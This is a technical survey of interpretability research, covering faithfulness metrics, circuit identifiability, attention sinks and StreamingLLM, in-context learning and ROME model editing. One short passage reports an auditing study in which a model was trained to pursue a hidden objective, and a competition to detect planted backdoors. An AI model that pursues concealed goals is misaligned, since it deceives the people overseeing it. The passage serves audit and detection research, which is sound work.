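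| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people, but the words that LIME ranked highest mattered more to the model. Across the seven datasets, attention agreed best with people on five, while LIME did best on both measures of faithfulness on six. On five datasets, attention's comprehensiveness was within 0.01 of that of random scores. These results are strong evidence that plausibility and faithfulness can diverge, but weaker evidence that LIME is the most faithful method, because LIME computes its scores by deleting words, which is also how the two measures test them.

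A text with many words missing is unlike the training data, so the probability may fall even if the model did not rely on the deleted words. Attribution methods that remove words have the same problem. Comparing the result with random deletions helps, since these also produce strange texts, but it does not fully correct for the strangeness, because deleting "wonderful" may make a sentence stranger than deleting "the".

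Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed retraining the model on inputs from which the high-scoring parts are already missing. However, the retrained model may learn to use other evidence, so the test no longer concerns the original model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead train their model, Steerling-8B, to restore masked tokens in texts with anything from none to all of the tokens masked. The model therefore learns that a mask means there is no information at that position. The developers, who work at Guide Labs, argue that this makes inputs with missing words normal for the model. This solution is not available for models with ordinary training.

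### Measures that disagree

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compared six measures of faithfulness. For the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", two of them gave these rankings, with 1 as the most faithful.

| Method | Sufficiency | Share of words to delete before the predicted class changes |
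|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |

LIME is the best method by one measure and the worst by the other. Both measures are reasonable, but the words that are enough to keep a prediction are not necessarily the ones whose removal overturns it. Any claim that one method is more faithful than another should therefore specify the measure used.

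To choose between the measures, Chan and colleagues tested whether each distinguished real explanations from random ones. For each combination of model and dataset, they drew 8,000 pairs, each containing an attribution method's scores for a text and random scores for the same text. They defined a measure's diagnosticity as the share of pairs in which it rated the method's scores as more faithful. The table gives averages over three datasets for BERT and for a convolutional network, an older type of classifier.

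| Measure | BERT (%) | Convolutional network (%) | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Correlation of scores with probability as words are added | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Correlation of scores with probability as single words are deleted | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Share of words to delete before the class changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
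| Whether deleting the top word changes the class | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

The last measure does badly because deleting one word rarely changes the predicted class, which leaves most pairs tied. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are among the most accurate measures and need few runs.

Even comprehensiveness scored the real explanation no higher than the random one in almost a quarter of the pairs. It is therefore better suited to comparing averages over many texts than to judging a single explanation. The comparison also assumes that attribution methods are more faithful than random scores, so it could not reveal a method that is no better than chance. Researchers mostly want to use these measures to rank good methods, which is harder than telling an explanation from random numbers.

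### Models with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by arranging to know part of the true explanation in advance. Bastings and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in text classifiers by inserting artificial tokens that predicted the label into the training data. They then checked on new texts that the model had learned to rely on these tokens. A faithful attribution should rank the planted tokens highest.

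Suppose a shortcut consists of two tokens and a method ranks them first and fourth. Only one of the method's top two tokens is part of the shortcut, so its precision is 50 per cent. A developer would have to check the top four tokens to find both parts of the shortcut.

Bastings and colleagues tested four families of attribution methods, including integrated gradients and LIME, on BERT and recurrent networks. Some of the most popular variants did poorly even on the simplest shortcuts. Results depended on the model and the task, so the researchers advise repeating the test for each new combination. But a planted token is an unusually clear cue, so a method that finds it may still fail when the evidence is spread over a whole paragraph.

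To test circuit explanations, researchers can use Transformers compiled from known programs, as Miller and colleagues did. But compiled weights look very different from trained ones. InterpBench (2024) therefore trains Transformers to follow a given circuit and prevents components outside it from affecting the output.

MIB, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares methods on four tasks and five models, including one from InterpBench. In the part on circuits, attribution patching and methods that learn which connections to switch off did best. Only the InterpBench model has a known circuit. For the others, MIB scores how well circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour, and these scores depend on the choice of ablation.

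The other part of MIB tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Researchers replace the proposed part of an activation vector with its value from another prompt and check whether the answer changes as the variable predicts. Distributed alignment search, which learns the relevant directions from examples of such replacements, did best. The features of sparse autoencoders did no better than the individual numbers in the vector. The benchmark favours distributed alignment search, which trains on the kind of intervention used for scoring. The result for sparse features is still informative, because the individual numbers had no such advantage.

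Researchers can also build a model so that part of the explanation is true by design. DeYoung and colleagues tested pairs of networks in which one selects snippets of a text and the other makes a prediction from those snippets alone. The snippets necessarily contain everything the second network used, but they don't explain why the first network selected them. The effect on performance varied by task. For checking claims against documents, a pair of BERT models reached an F1 score of 0.877, against 0.870 for a BERT-based model that had the full text. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 0.733 and 0.960, respectively.

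### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Tests of faithfulness are most useful if only one explanation can pass them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standard tests for mechanisms guarantee this. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameters. By analogy, they call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria.

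A tiny invented network shows how the problem arises. The network has two inputs, A and B, which are 0 or 1, and it should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has two neurons:

h(1) = A + B

h(2) = max(0, A + B − 1)

output = h(1) − 2 h(2)

| Inputs | h(1) | h(2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

According to one explanation, h(1) represents "at least one input is 1", h(2) represents "both are 1", and the network outputs 1 if the first statement is true and the second is false. According to a rival explanation, h(1) represents the answer, because it is 1 exactly when the answer is 1, and the rest of the network only passes the answer on. Both explanations fit every row of the table.

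An intervention can separate them. Suppose we give the network one input of 1, so that h(2) is 0, but set h(1) to 2, its value when both inputs are 1. The output is 2, which counts as a 1 if we round to the nearer of 0 and 1. The "at least one, but not both" explanation predicts a 1, while its rival predicts a 0, so the rival fails. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often an explanation gets such predictions right:

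accuracy = correct predictions / interventions tested

Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation of a network can be perfectly accurate. They trained networks on logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They examined two ways of finding a mechanism. Researchers can find a circuit first and then interpret its parts, as with the name circuit in GPT-2 Small, or they can propose an algorithm first and then search the activations for a place where the network might carry it out.

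Neither approach gave a unique result. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. Several algorithms reached an accuracy of 1, and each could be matched to more than one part of the network. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the same function as the invented example. The researchers tried only two algorithms on it and found perfect implementations of each in several places.

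Explanations of the same behaviour can differ without contradicting each other, for example in their level of detail. Méloux and colleagues therefore counted explanations as incompatible only if they had the same goal and simplified the network in the same way, but named different algorithms or different locations. Some explanations may name different locations because the network has real redundancy, as with GPT-2's backup name movers. Those explanations are incomplete but don't conflict. It is harder to reconcile two different algorithms that both pass the tests.

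The experiments show that an explanation can pass the tests without being the only one that would, but they do not establish how common this problem is in language models. Nobody can list all the alternative explanations in a large model, so a researcher who reports a single circuit has usually not ruled out the others.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several possible responses, including giving up on uniqueness and accepting any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. This is reasonable if the rival explanations make the same predictions for every input and every change that matters to the user. If they differ on new inputs, the choice between them matters, and those inputs can be used to test them further.

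Another response is to apply stricter criteria or require several kinds of evidence at once. For the name circuit, the completeness test ruled out the 13-head version that looked better on faithfulness alone. Additional tests can eliminate rival explanations, but they cannot guarantee that only one will remain.

Madsen and colleagues would rather change the model than the tests. They cite Méloux and colleagues in arguing that explanations are unreliable when nothing in training ties them to the computation. In Steerling-8B, labelled concepts contribute separately to each output token's score, so their contributions add up exactly and the last step of the computation is unambiguous. Explaining how the earlier layers determine which concepts apply still requires the usual methods.

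### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found regions in its brain that seemed to respond to social emotions. A scan covers thousands of small regions, and some will appear to respond by chance. With 50,000 regions and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the expected number of false discoveries is 500.

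One paper argues that attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. In Heap and colleagues' experiments with Pythia, for example, feature labels often scored about as well in random models as in trained ones.

As a remedy, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state what alternative they are testing it against and how uncertain the result is. For a circuit, this could mean comparing its score with the scores of random circuits of the same size, and reporting how often each head reappears when they repeat the search on a new sample of prompts. Repeating the search would not be enough on its own, because more data cannot distinguish between two explanations that fit all possible data equally well.

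Some findings in a random network are correct. Random layers preserve much of the information in their input, so a probe can correctly identify the current word even though the network never learned to represent it. A random network is therefore a good comparison for claims about what a model learned, but a poor one for claims about what information is present. Some measures distinguish trained models from random ones, such as the range of tokens on which Heap and colleagues' features were active.

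### How researchers test explanations in practice

Moshkovitz and colleagues examined how often explainability papers do any of this. They searched the abstracts of three machine-learning conferences for words such as "interpretability" and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the relevant papers. The model then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the remaining 617 papers.

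| Claim made in the paper | Share of papers (%) |
|---|---|
| It proposes a new method | 77 |
| It tests faithfulness | 56 |
| It proposes a new measure for evaluating explanations | 17 |
| It gives a formal definition of its aim | 11 |
| It includes a user study | 11 |

More than half of the papers claim to test faithfulness, but few define what they are trying to achieve. Without a definition, it is hard to tell which test results would count against a method. User studies measure other things, such as whether an explanation helps people predict a model's behaviour, so their absence is little evidence for or against faithfulness.

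These figures are rough. The language model recorded what papers claimed, not whether their tests were any good. The researchers checked its answers on 25 paper-question pairs and agreed with 22 of them (88 per cent). With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent. This uncertainty matters most for rare answers, because an error rate of about 12 per cent is as large as the share of papers with a user study.

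The papers are also several years old. Moshkovitz and colleagues date them to 2023 and 2024, although their results include one conference from 2025. Applications in computer vision were more common than those in language. The results were similar for a further 108 papers from a 2025 conference on language research, of which 66 per cent proposed new methods, 4 per cent gave formal definitions and 20 per cent included user studies. None of these samples covers conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

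Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who had used explainability methods in a recent project. Of the 43 who replied, they excluded nine who had used only models that are interpretable by design. Most of the remaining 34 researchers and practitioners worked at universities. Twenty-four had used attribution methods, but they named 16 different techniques. Eighteen of the 34 chose a method partly because it was easy to use or well documented, and only 10 partly because it had rigorous research behind it.

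When asked how they had checked that their explanations were correct, 15 respondents said they had compared them with expert knowledge and 12 had used a quantitative measure. Eight had not checked, including five who assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations. Comparing explanations with expert knowledge or with one's own expectations tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Fifteen respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, yet 26 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. With so few respondents, each answer shifts a result by about three percentage points, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

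Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers should prioritize definitions and tests over new methods. They also want papers to make claims that an experiment could refute. One objection is that deep learning itself advanced by trial and error, with theory following later. They reply that deep learning researchers could see which methods worked because accuracy on shared benchmarks improved. Explainability, they say, has no comparably clear sign of progress. MIB is an attempt to provide one, but its largest model has 8 billion parameters, and most of its models have no known circuit to check against.

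## What it means to use an explanation

If several explanations can pass the same tests, one response is to ask what each explanation lets people do. Orgad and colleagues call interpretability research actionable if it produces insights that guide actions towards goals outside that research, such as a more accurate model or a better decision about when to trust one. An action counts only if people would not have taken it without the insight.

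That condition is hard to check because it depends on what people would have done without the explanation. Suppose a team finds that a model gives little weight to the middle of long prompts, so the team moves its key instructions to the top. If the team would have tried several orders anyway and kept the best one, the finding did not change what it did.

Orgad and colleagues rate actionability on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action. A remark that a result "could inform safety research" scores low, and exact instructions score high. Validation is how strong the evidence is that the action is useful. They rate the name circuit in GPT-2 Small and the view of MLP layers as memories low on both scales, although they value such exploratory work as a basis for later methods. Some proposals for checking scientific models are concrete but untested. Editing methods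 built on the memory view score high on both scales.

The two scales describe the action and don't measure how much the explanation contributed to it. A precise, well-tested method can score high on both even if the explanation cited to support it contributed nothing.

### Four relations between explanation and intervention

An intervention is a change people make to get different behaviour from a model. An explanation can be connected with an intervention in at least four ways.

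| Relation | What follows if the explanation is false |
|---|---|
| The explanation inspired the intervention | The intervention may still work |
| The explanation fixes where to intervene | The chosen place should be no better than others |
| People offer the intervention's success as evidence for the explanation | The success had another cause |
| The intervention works without the explanation | Nothing changes |

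One intervention can fall into several rows, since a method based on a false idea can still work for other reasons. For example, locate-then-edit methods use causal tracing to choose which weights to change, and some researchers also treat successful edits as evidence that the tracing was right.

How strong such evidence is depends on how likely the intervention was to succeed anyway:

odds after success = odds before × P(success if true) / P(success if false)

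Suppose an explanation is as likely to be true as false, and an edit based on it would succeed 90 per cent of the time if it were true. If the edit would succeed 80 per cent of the time even if the explanation were false, a success raises the probability that the explanation is true only from 50 to 53 per cent. If the edit would succeed only 10 per cent of the time with a false explanation, a success raises that probability to 90 per cent. Researchers therefore need to try the same edit where the explanation predicts it will fail.

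### Attention sinks and StreamingLLM

StreamingLLM, which lets a model process very long texts by keeping their opening tokens, is one of the clearer cases of an explanation leading to a useful change. To avoid repeating work, a language model saves a key vector and a value vector for each token in every attention head. The key determines how much attention the token gets, and the value is what the head copies from it. These saved vectors form the KV cache, which grows with the text. Window attention saves memory by keeping only the vectors for the most recent tokens.

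In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) investigated why window attention fails. They ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens with a cache of 1,024 tokens and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 with window attention, which keeps only the latest tokens in the cache, and 5.40 when the cache held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

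Their explanation starts from the softmax function, here applied to a head's scores s:

weight(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σ exp(s(k)), summed over all tokens k in the cache

A head's attention weights must sum to one, even if no token is relevant to what the head does. Every later position can attend to the first tokens, so training can easily lead heads to put surplus attention on them. Xiao and colleagues call such tokens attention sinks. In Llama-2-7B, heads above the two lowest layers attended heavily to the first token.

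Suppose, as an invented example, that exp(s) is 90 for the first token, which is the sink, and 1 for each of ten others. The first token gets a weight of 0.90 and the others get 0.01 each. Removing the first token raises the others' weights to 0.10 each, so the head copies ten times as much from tokens that previously had almost no weight.

Xiao and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that the opening words carry important information, by replacing the first four tokens with line breaks. Perplexity was 5.60, nearly as good as with the original words, so the tokens matter mainly because of their position, not their meaning.

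Models differ in how much they depend on their sinks. The table shows perplexity on a longer collection of books, with the total cache size held constant for each model.

| First tokens kept | Llama-2-7B | MPT-7B | Falcon-7B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,359.95 | 460.29 | 17.90 | 21.62 |
| One | 11.88 | 14.99 | 12.12 | 11.95 |
| Two | 10.51 | 15.00 | 12.12 | 12.09 |
| Four | 9.59 | 14.99 | 12.12 | 12.09 |
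| Eight | 9.54 | 14.98 | 12.12 | 12.02 |

Xiao and colleagues suggest that models use several sinks because their training texts did not all begin with the same token. This may be right for Llama-2-7B, which gained much from keeping more than one token, but the other three models gained little.

StreamingLLM also depends on numbering tokens by their place in the cache rather than in the original text, a detail missing from the explanation. If the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8, the method numbers them 0 to 6. With this numbering, perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens in models from all four families. StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times as fast as recomputing the whole window for each new token.

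Keeping the attention sinks and a recent window does not give a model a longer memory. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) points out that this method discards everything in between, whatever it contains. If a user mentions an allergy early in a long conversation, the model can no longer use that message once it leaves the window.

Xiao and colleagues also used the explanation to propose a change to training. They trained three models with 160 million parameters, including an ordinary one and one with a learned sink token at the start of every training text. When the cache kept one initial token, perplexity was 18.49 for the ordinary model and 18.01 for the learned-sink model. The gain was small, since the ordinary model reached 18.05 with two initial tokens.

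The third model had a modified softmax, whose weights can sum to less than one:

weight(j) = exp(s(j)) / (1 + Σ exp(s(k)))

This model's perplexity was 29,214 without the first tokens and 19.90 with one of them, worse than the ordinary model in both cases. If heads used those tokens only to get rid of surplus attention, the model should not have needed them. So either the surplus-attention explanation is incomplete, or a fixed 1 is a poor substitute for a sink that the model can learn.

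Later designs offer more flexible substitutes. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, each head learns its own number in place of the 1. The Qwen team's gated attention, from the same year, multiplies a head's output by a gate computed from the input. The gate can be close to zero, so a head can contribute almost nothing regardless of which tokens it attends to.

The explanation inspired StreamingLLM and showed which tokens to keep. Engineers might have found by trial and error that keeping a few opening tokens helps, but they would have had less reason to train a model with a learned sink, a token that carries no information. Training with the sink is therefore the better example of an action that depended on the explanation.

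### Learning a task from the prompt

In in-context learning, a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", it may continue with "small". Luo and Specia describe two findings about how this works that each led to an intervention.

Researchers used causal tracing to find a small number of attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. They can extract this vector from prompts that give examples of opposites and add it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples. If the model then gives the opposite of a new word, the vector was enough to make it perform the task. Luo and Specia report that adding function vectors together can trigger more complex tasks.

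Here the explanation determines where to intervene, and the result is evidence for the explanation. The evidence is strongest if vectors from other heads do not have the same effect. The result shows that the vector can set the task, but not that the model relies only on that vector when the prompt contains examples. Other heads might carry the same information, like the backup heads in the name circuit.

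The other finding is that the labels in a prompt, such as "positive" and "negative" after example film reviews, act as anchors. The model gathers information about each example at its label, then draws on the labels to make its prediction. Luo and Specia report that changing how much weight the anchors get improves performance.

That improvement supports the explanation less directly, because tuning the weights on additional labelled reviews might improve results whichever words developers adjust. A fair test would be to tune the same number of weights on other words, using the same reviews. If this worked equally well, the method would still be useful, but its success would not show that labels have a special role.

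### Did SERAC need the memory view?

SERAC, the editor that leaves the original model unchanged, is a harder case. Luo and Specia write that memory-based editors store corrections "based on the explainability finding of key-value memories". On this view of MLP layers, a neuron detects a pattern (the key) and outputs information associated with it (the value).

The memory in SERAC is something else. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, store each correction as ordinary text outside the model. A classifier g estimates the probability that a question x falls within the scope of a stored correction z. If z* is the correction with the highest probability, then

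answer = original model's answer to x, if g(z*, x) < 0.5

answer = second model's answer to x given z*, otherwise

Suppose someone stores the false correction that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. If a user asks which city to visit to see the tower, the classifier might estimate a 0.9 probability that the correction applies, so the second model answers. For a question about the Louvre, the estimate might be 0.1, so the original model answers as before. The system never reads or changes the original model's MLP layers.

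Mitchell and colleagues avoided gradients because of a 2021 study of modularity, which suggested that separate parts of a neural network may handle different inputs. The gradient for one correction may therefore give little information about which other answers should change. They do not mention the memory view or cite the 2021 paper on key-value memories that Luo and Specia cite, and they mention methods that edit particular neurons only as other approaches to editing.

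In a demanding test with ten corrections at once, SERAC gave the desired answer to 91 per cent of the questions that the corrections should affect. The best alternative, which looked up stored answers by similarity, did so for 52 per cent. SERAC changed about 3 per cent of the answers that should have stayed the same. When Mitchell and colleagues used the same editor with T5 models of different sizes, the results were nearly identical.

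The results depend on the components, however. When the original model received the stored correction in its prompt and had to answer the question itself, the success rate fell to 28 per cent. In a fact-checking task, the classifier was the weak point, correctly excluding only 71 per cent of claims that resembled a correction but fell outside its scope.

By Orgad and colleagues' definition, SERAC does not count as acting on the memory view. It might count as acting on the modularity study, if Mitchell and colleagues would otherwise have kept using gradients. But they also had a practical reason to stop, since existing gradient-based editors performed poorly when making many corrections at once. The paper does not establish which reason was decisive.

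Orgad and colleagues cite a similar example, a system that sends easy questions to cheaper models and matches GPT-4's performance at up to 98 per cent lower cost. In an appendix, they acknowledge that the system relies on a separate scoring function and not directly on interpretability. The example illustrates how useful reliable estimates of a model's uncertainty would be, but it doesn't show that explanations can provide them.

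### Use without changing the model

An explanation can also guide a decision without any change to the model. A doctor may override a model's recommendation, or a developer may decide not to release a model. Orgad and colleagues count both as actions, along with uses outside AI development. In one of their examples, researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters.

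Explanations can also be used to audit a model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only query the model, failed. The exercise shows that greater access can help auditors, but it does not show how much the sparse autoencoders contributed, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals.

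Orgad and colleagues also cite Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They describe a competition to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that the organisers had planted in image classifiers. Explanations that synthesised images of what a network responds to helped people detect 49 per cent of the backdoors, significantly more than methods that relied on existing images. About half still went undetected, even though the organisers knew that each one existed.

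Faithfulness matters more for these uses than for StreamingLLM. Engineers can measure perplexity and keep a method that works, even if they are wrong about why it works. An auditor who wrongly concludes that a model has no hidden objective may not discover the mistake before the model is released. Researchers therefore have to compare people's decisions with and without an explanation to show that it helps. Orgad and colleagues note that explanations did not reliably improve people's performance in earlier studies.

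### What citations reveal about use

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, studied use on a larger scale. They built a network of 185,384 papers from two leading language processing conferences between 2018 and 2023 and their references and citations. They also surveyed 138 people in the field, 61 per cent of whom did not work on interpretability or model analysis.

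Other researchers cited the most influential papers on interpretability and analysis mainly as background, less often for their methods and least often to compare results. But some papers drew on them heavily. Mosbach and colleagues examined 456 papers from other areas that the citation database Semantic Scholar marked as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited papers on interpretability and analysis. More than a third of the 456 proposed new methods. Of the 50 most-cited papers from other areas, 22 were highly influenced by at least one paper on interpretability or analysis.

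Orgad and colleagues summarise this study as showing that most citations "do not credit changes to training, architecture, or evaluation". The data do not show this, because the database labels citations as background, methods or results, but does not record whether a finding changed how someone trained or designed a model.

The more encouraging results also call for caution. Mosbach and colleagues define their subject broadly enough to include datasets for measuring stereotypes, and many of the new methods that reduce bias cite those datasets. A dataset can be essential to a method without explaining how a model works. Mosbach and colleagues also judged the papers' themes from titles and abstracts, which seldom reveal whether the authors would have developed the same method without the cited finding.

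The survey comes closer to answering that question, though it relies on people's impressions. Of the respondents who worked in other areas, 60 per cent said that interpretability and analysis work had given them research ideas. Most respondents thought that progress between 2019 and 2024 would have been slower without such work, but not impossible. Those who did this work themselves rated its effect on progress lower than the others did, perhaps because they know its weaknesses better or because the others have read only its most successful papers.

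### Understanding before use

Several respondents rejected judging this research by its effect on other work. They considered understanding valuable in itself, and one wrote that without it "we're not doing science". David Bau, whom Orgad and colleagues cite, makes a more practical case for research driven by curiosity. He argues that nobody can yet predict which findings will be useful, so a field that demands immediate applications may discard the ones it will need later.

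Orgad and colleagues reply that they do not disagree. They do not require every paper to lead to an action, but they think the field will have more impact if researchers keep track of what their findings make possible. They add that applying a finding also tests it, because an artefact of one method of analysis is unlikely to be useful elsewhere.

This reply answers Bau's argument only if reviewers do not demand applications too early. Orgad and colleagues want actionability to be a core criterion for evaluating research, yet one of their main examples of influential work, the view of MLP layers as memories, scored low on both of their scales when it appeared. Its practical value became clear only when other researchers built editing methods on it. Applying a finding is also a weaker test than they suggest, because a method can succeed for reasons unrelated to the explanation behind it.

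## Editing facts in a model's weights

Model editing is meant to change one fact in a model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, without retraining the model or altering anything else it has learned. The best-known methods use causal tracing to choose which weights to change, so they are also a test of whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps in changing it.

### MLP layers as memories

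If we leave out the constant terms, an MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = Σ f(x · k(i)) v(i), summed over all neurons i

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) call the weight vector k(i) a key and v(i) a value. The nonlinear function f sets weak matches between the input x and a key to or near zero.

To find out what the keys respond to, graduate students looked for patterns in the training passages that activated them most. They studied a sample of 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 25 passages for each key. They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 per key on average. Keys in lower layers mostly responded to wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while keys in upper layers responded more to subjects, such as television shows.

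The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to each value and checked whether the top token matched the one that followed the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers, and the match rate rose to only 3.5 per cent in the upper ones. That is far above chance (0.0004 per cent), and the test is strict because it uses a single passage and a single token. Still, the result does not support the idea that each neuron stores one fact. A typical input also activates hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top token differed from every value's top token. The memory view has nevertheless lasted, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories with the features of trained dictionaries.

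Dai and colleagues (2022) tried to edit facts by changing individual neurons. Their method uses gradients to find the "knowledge neurons" that contribute most to a fact, then adds a multiple of the new answer's embedding to those neurons' values. They demonstrated it on BERT. When Meng and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 XL, it had little effect.

### How ROME computes an edit

Meng and colleagues' own method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the whole matrix of values as one memory. Let W be this matrix, and let k now stand for the list of all the neurons' activations at one position. The layer's output is then v = Wk. To make the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome", ROME takes three steps.

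1. It places "The Eiffel Tower" after 50 short random texts, runs the model on each, and averages the activations at "Tower" in the chosen layer. The average is the key k*.
2. It searches for a vector v* that makes "Rome" likely when it replaces the layer's output at "Tower". A penalty keeps the predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the tower remains a tower.
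3. It changes W to a new matrix W' for which W'k* = v*.

Many matrices meet the condition in step 3, and ROME picks the one that disturbs other memories least. Suppose that W already stores pairs of keys k(i) and values v(i) as well as possible, in the sense that it minimises Σ |Wk(i) − v(i)|². If W' = W + D, the change D adds Σ |Dk(i)|² to this error. ROME minimises the added error subject to Dk* = v* − Wk*. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives

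D C = Λ k*ᵀ, where C = Σ k(i) k(i)ᵀ

Here Λ is a column of multipliers, and C records how strongly neurons are active and which ones are active together. Multiplying by the inverse of C gives the update:

W' = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The condition W'k* = v* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

Meng and colleagues estimate C from the model's activations on a sample of Wikipedia text, because nobody can list all the facts a model has stored. The change has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. For any input, it can move the layer's output only along the direction Λ, by a distance that depends on how well the input's activations match C⁻¹k*.

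An invented layer with two neurons and one output shows why C matters. A positive output favours "Paris" and a negative one favours "Rome". One neuron is active for Paris landmarks in general, and the other for the Eiffel Tower in particular. The general neuron is active more often, so its diagonal entry in C is 4, while the other neuron's is 1. The off-diagonal entries are zero. The edit should change the output for the Eiffel Tower from 3 to −2.

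| Weights | Output for "Eiffel Tower", k* = (1, 1) | Output for "Louvre", k = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, W = (2, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Edited with C ignored, W' = (−0.5, −1.5) | −2 | −0.5 |
| Edited by ROME, W' = (1, −3) | −2 | 1 |

Both edits make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the edit that ignores the covariance matrix C also makes it place the Louvre there. ROME uses C to put most of the change on the neuron that other landmarks rarely activate.

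ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, from the same research group, can edit many at once. When it edits a single fact, MEMIT differs from ROME only in spreading the change over several layers, as Hase, Bansal and colleagues explain in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023).

### Measuring an edit

Researchers usually score edits on three properties. Efficacy is success on the prompt used to make the edit, generalisation is success on paraphrases of it, and locality is how well the model preserves unrelated facts.

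The two standard datasets are ZsRE and CounterFact. ZsRE contains questions with paraphrases, and researchers test locality on questions about unrelated facts. This locality test is too easy, since all the editors that Meng and colleagues tested on GPT-2 XL left accuracy on the unrelated questions between 23 and 25 per cent, compared with 24 per cent before editing. They therefore built CounterFact, which has 21,919 false statements for models to learn. It tests locality on similar subjects, so after an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris.

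The table shows results on CounterFact for GPT-2 XL. An edit counts as successful on a prompt if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. For prompts about similar subjects, the true answer has to stay more probable than the new one. MEND uses a second network, trained in advance, to predict suitable weight changes.

| Method | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
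| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method to do well on all three measures. But the scores compare the probabilities of only two answers. An edit passes if it raises the probability of "Rome" to 0.02 and lowers that of "Paris" to 0.01, even though the model will probably write something else.

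### Does tracing show where to edit?

The argument for choosing a layer by causal tracing has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Causal tracing finds the layer where a model stores a fact.
2. The best place to change a fact is the layer where the model stores it.
3. Therefore, causal tracing finds the best layer to edit.

Meng and colleagues offered evidence for the conclusion by applying ROME to GPT-2 XL at different layers and tokens. On average, edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the average causal trace also peaked. But the two averages can peak in the same place even if the trace of an individual fact does not predict where to edit that fact.

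Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and edited it separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured success by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability P the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

If the argument were right, facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, should be easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative at that layer, at −0.13, and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

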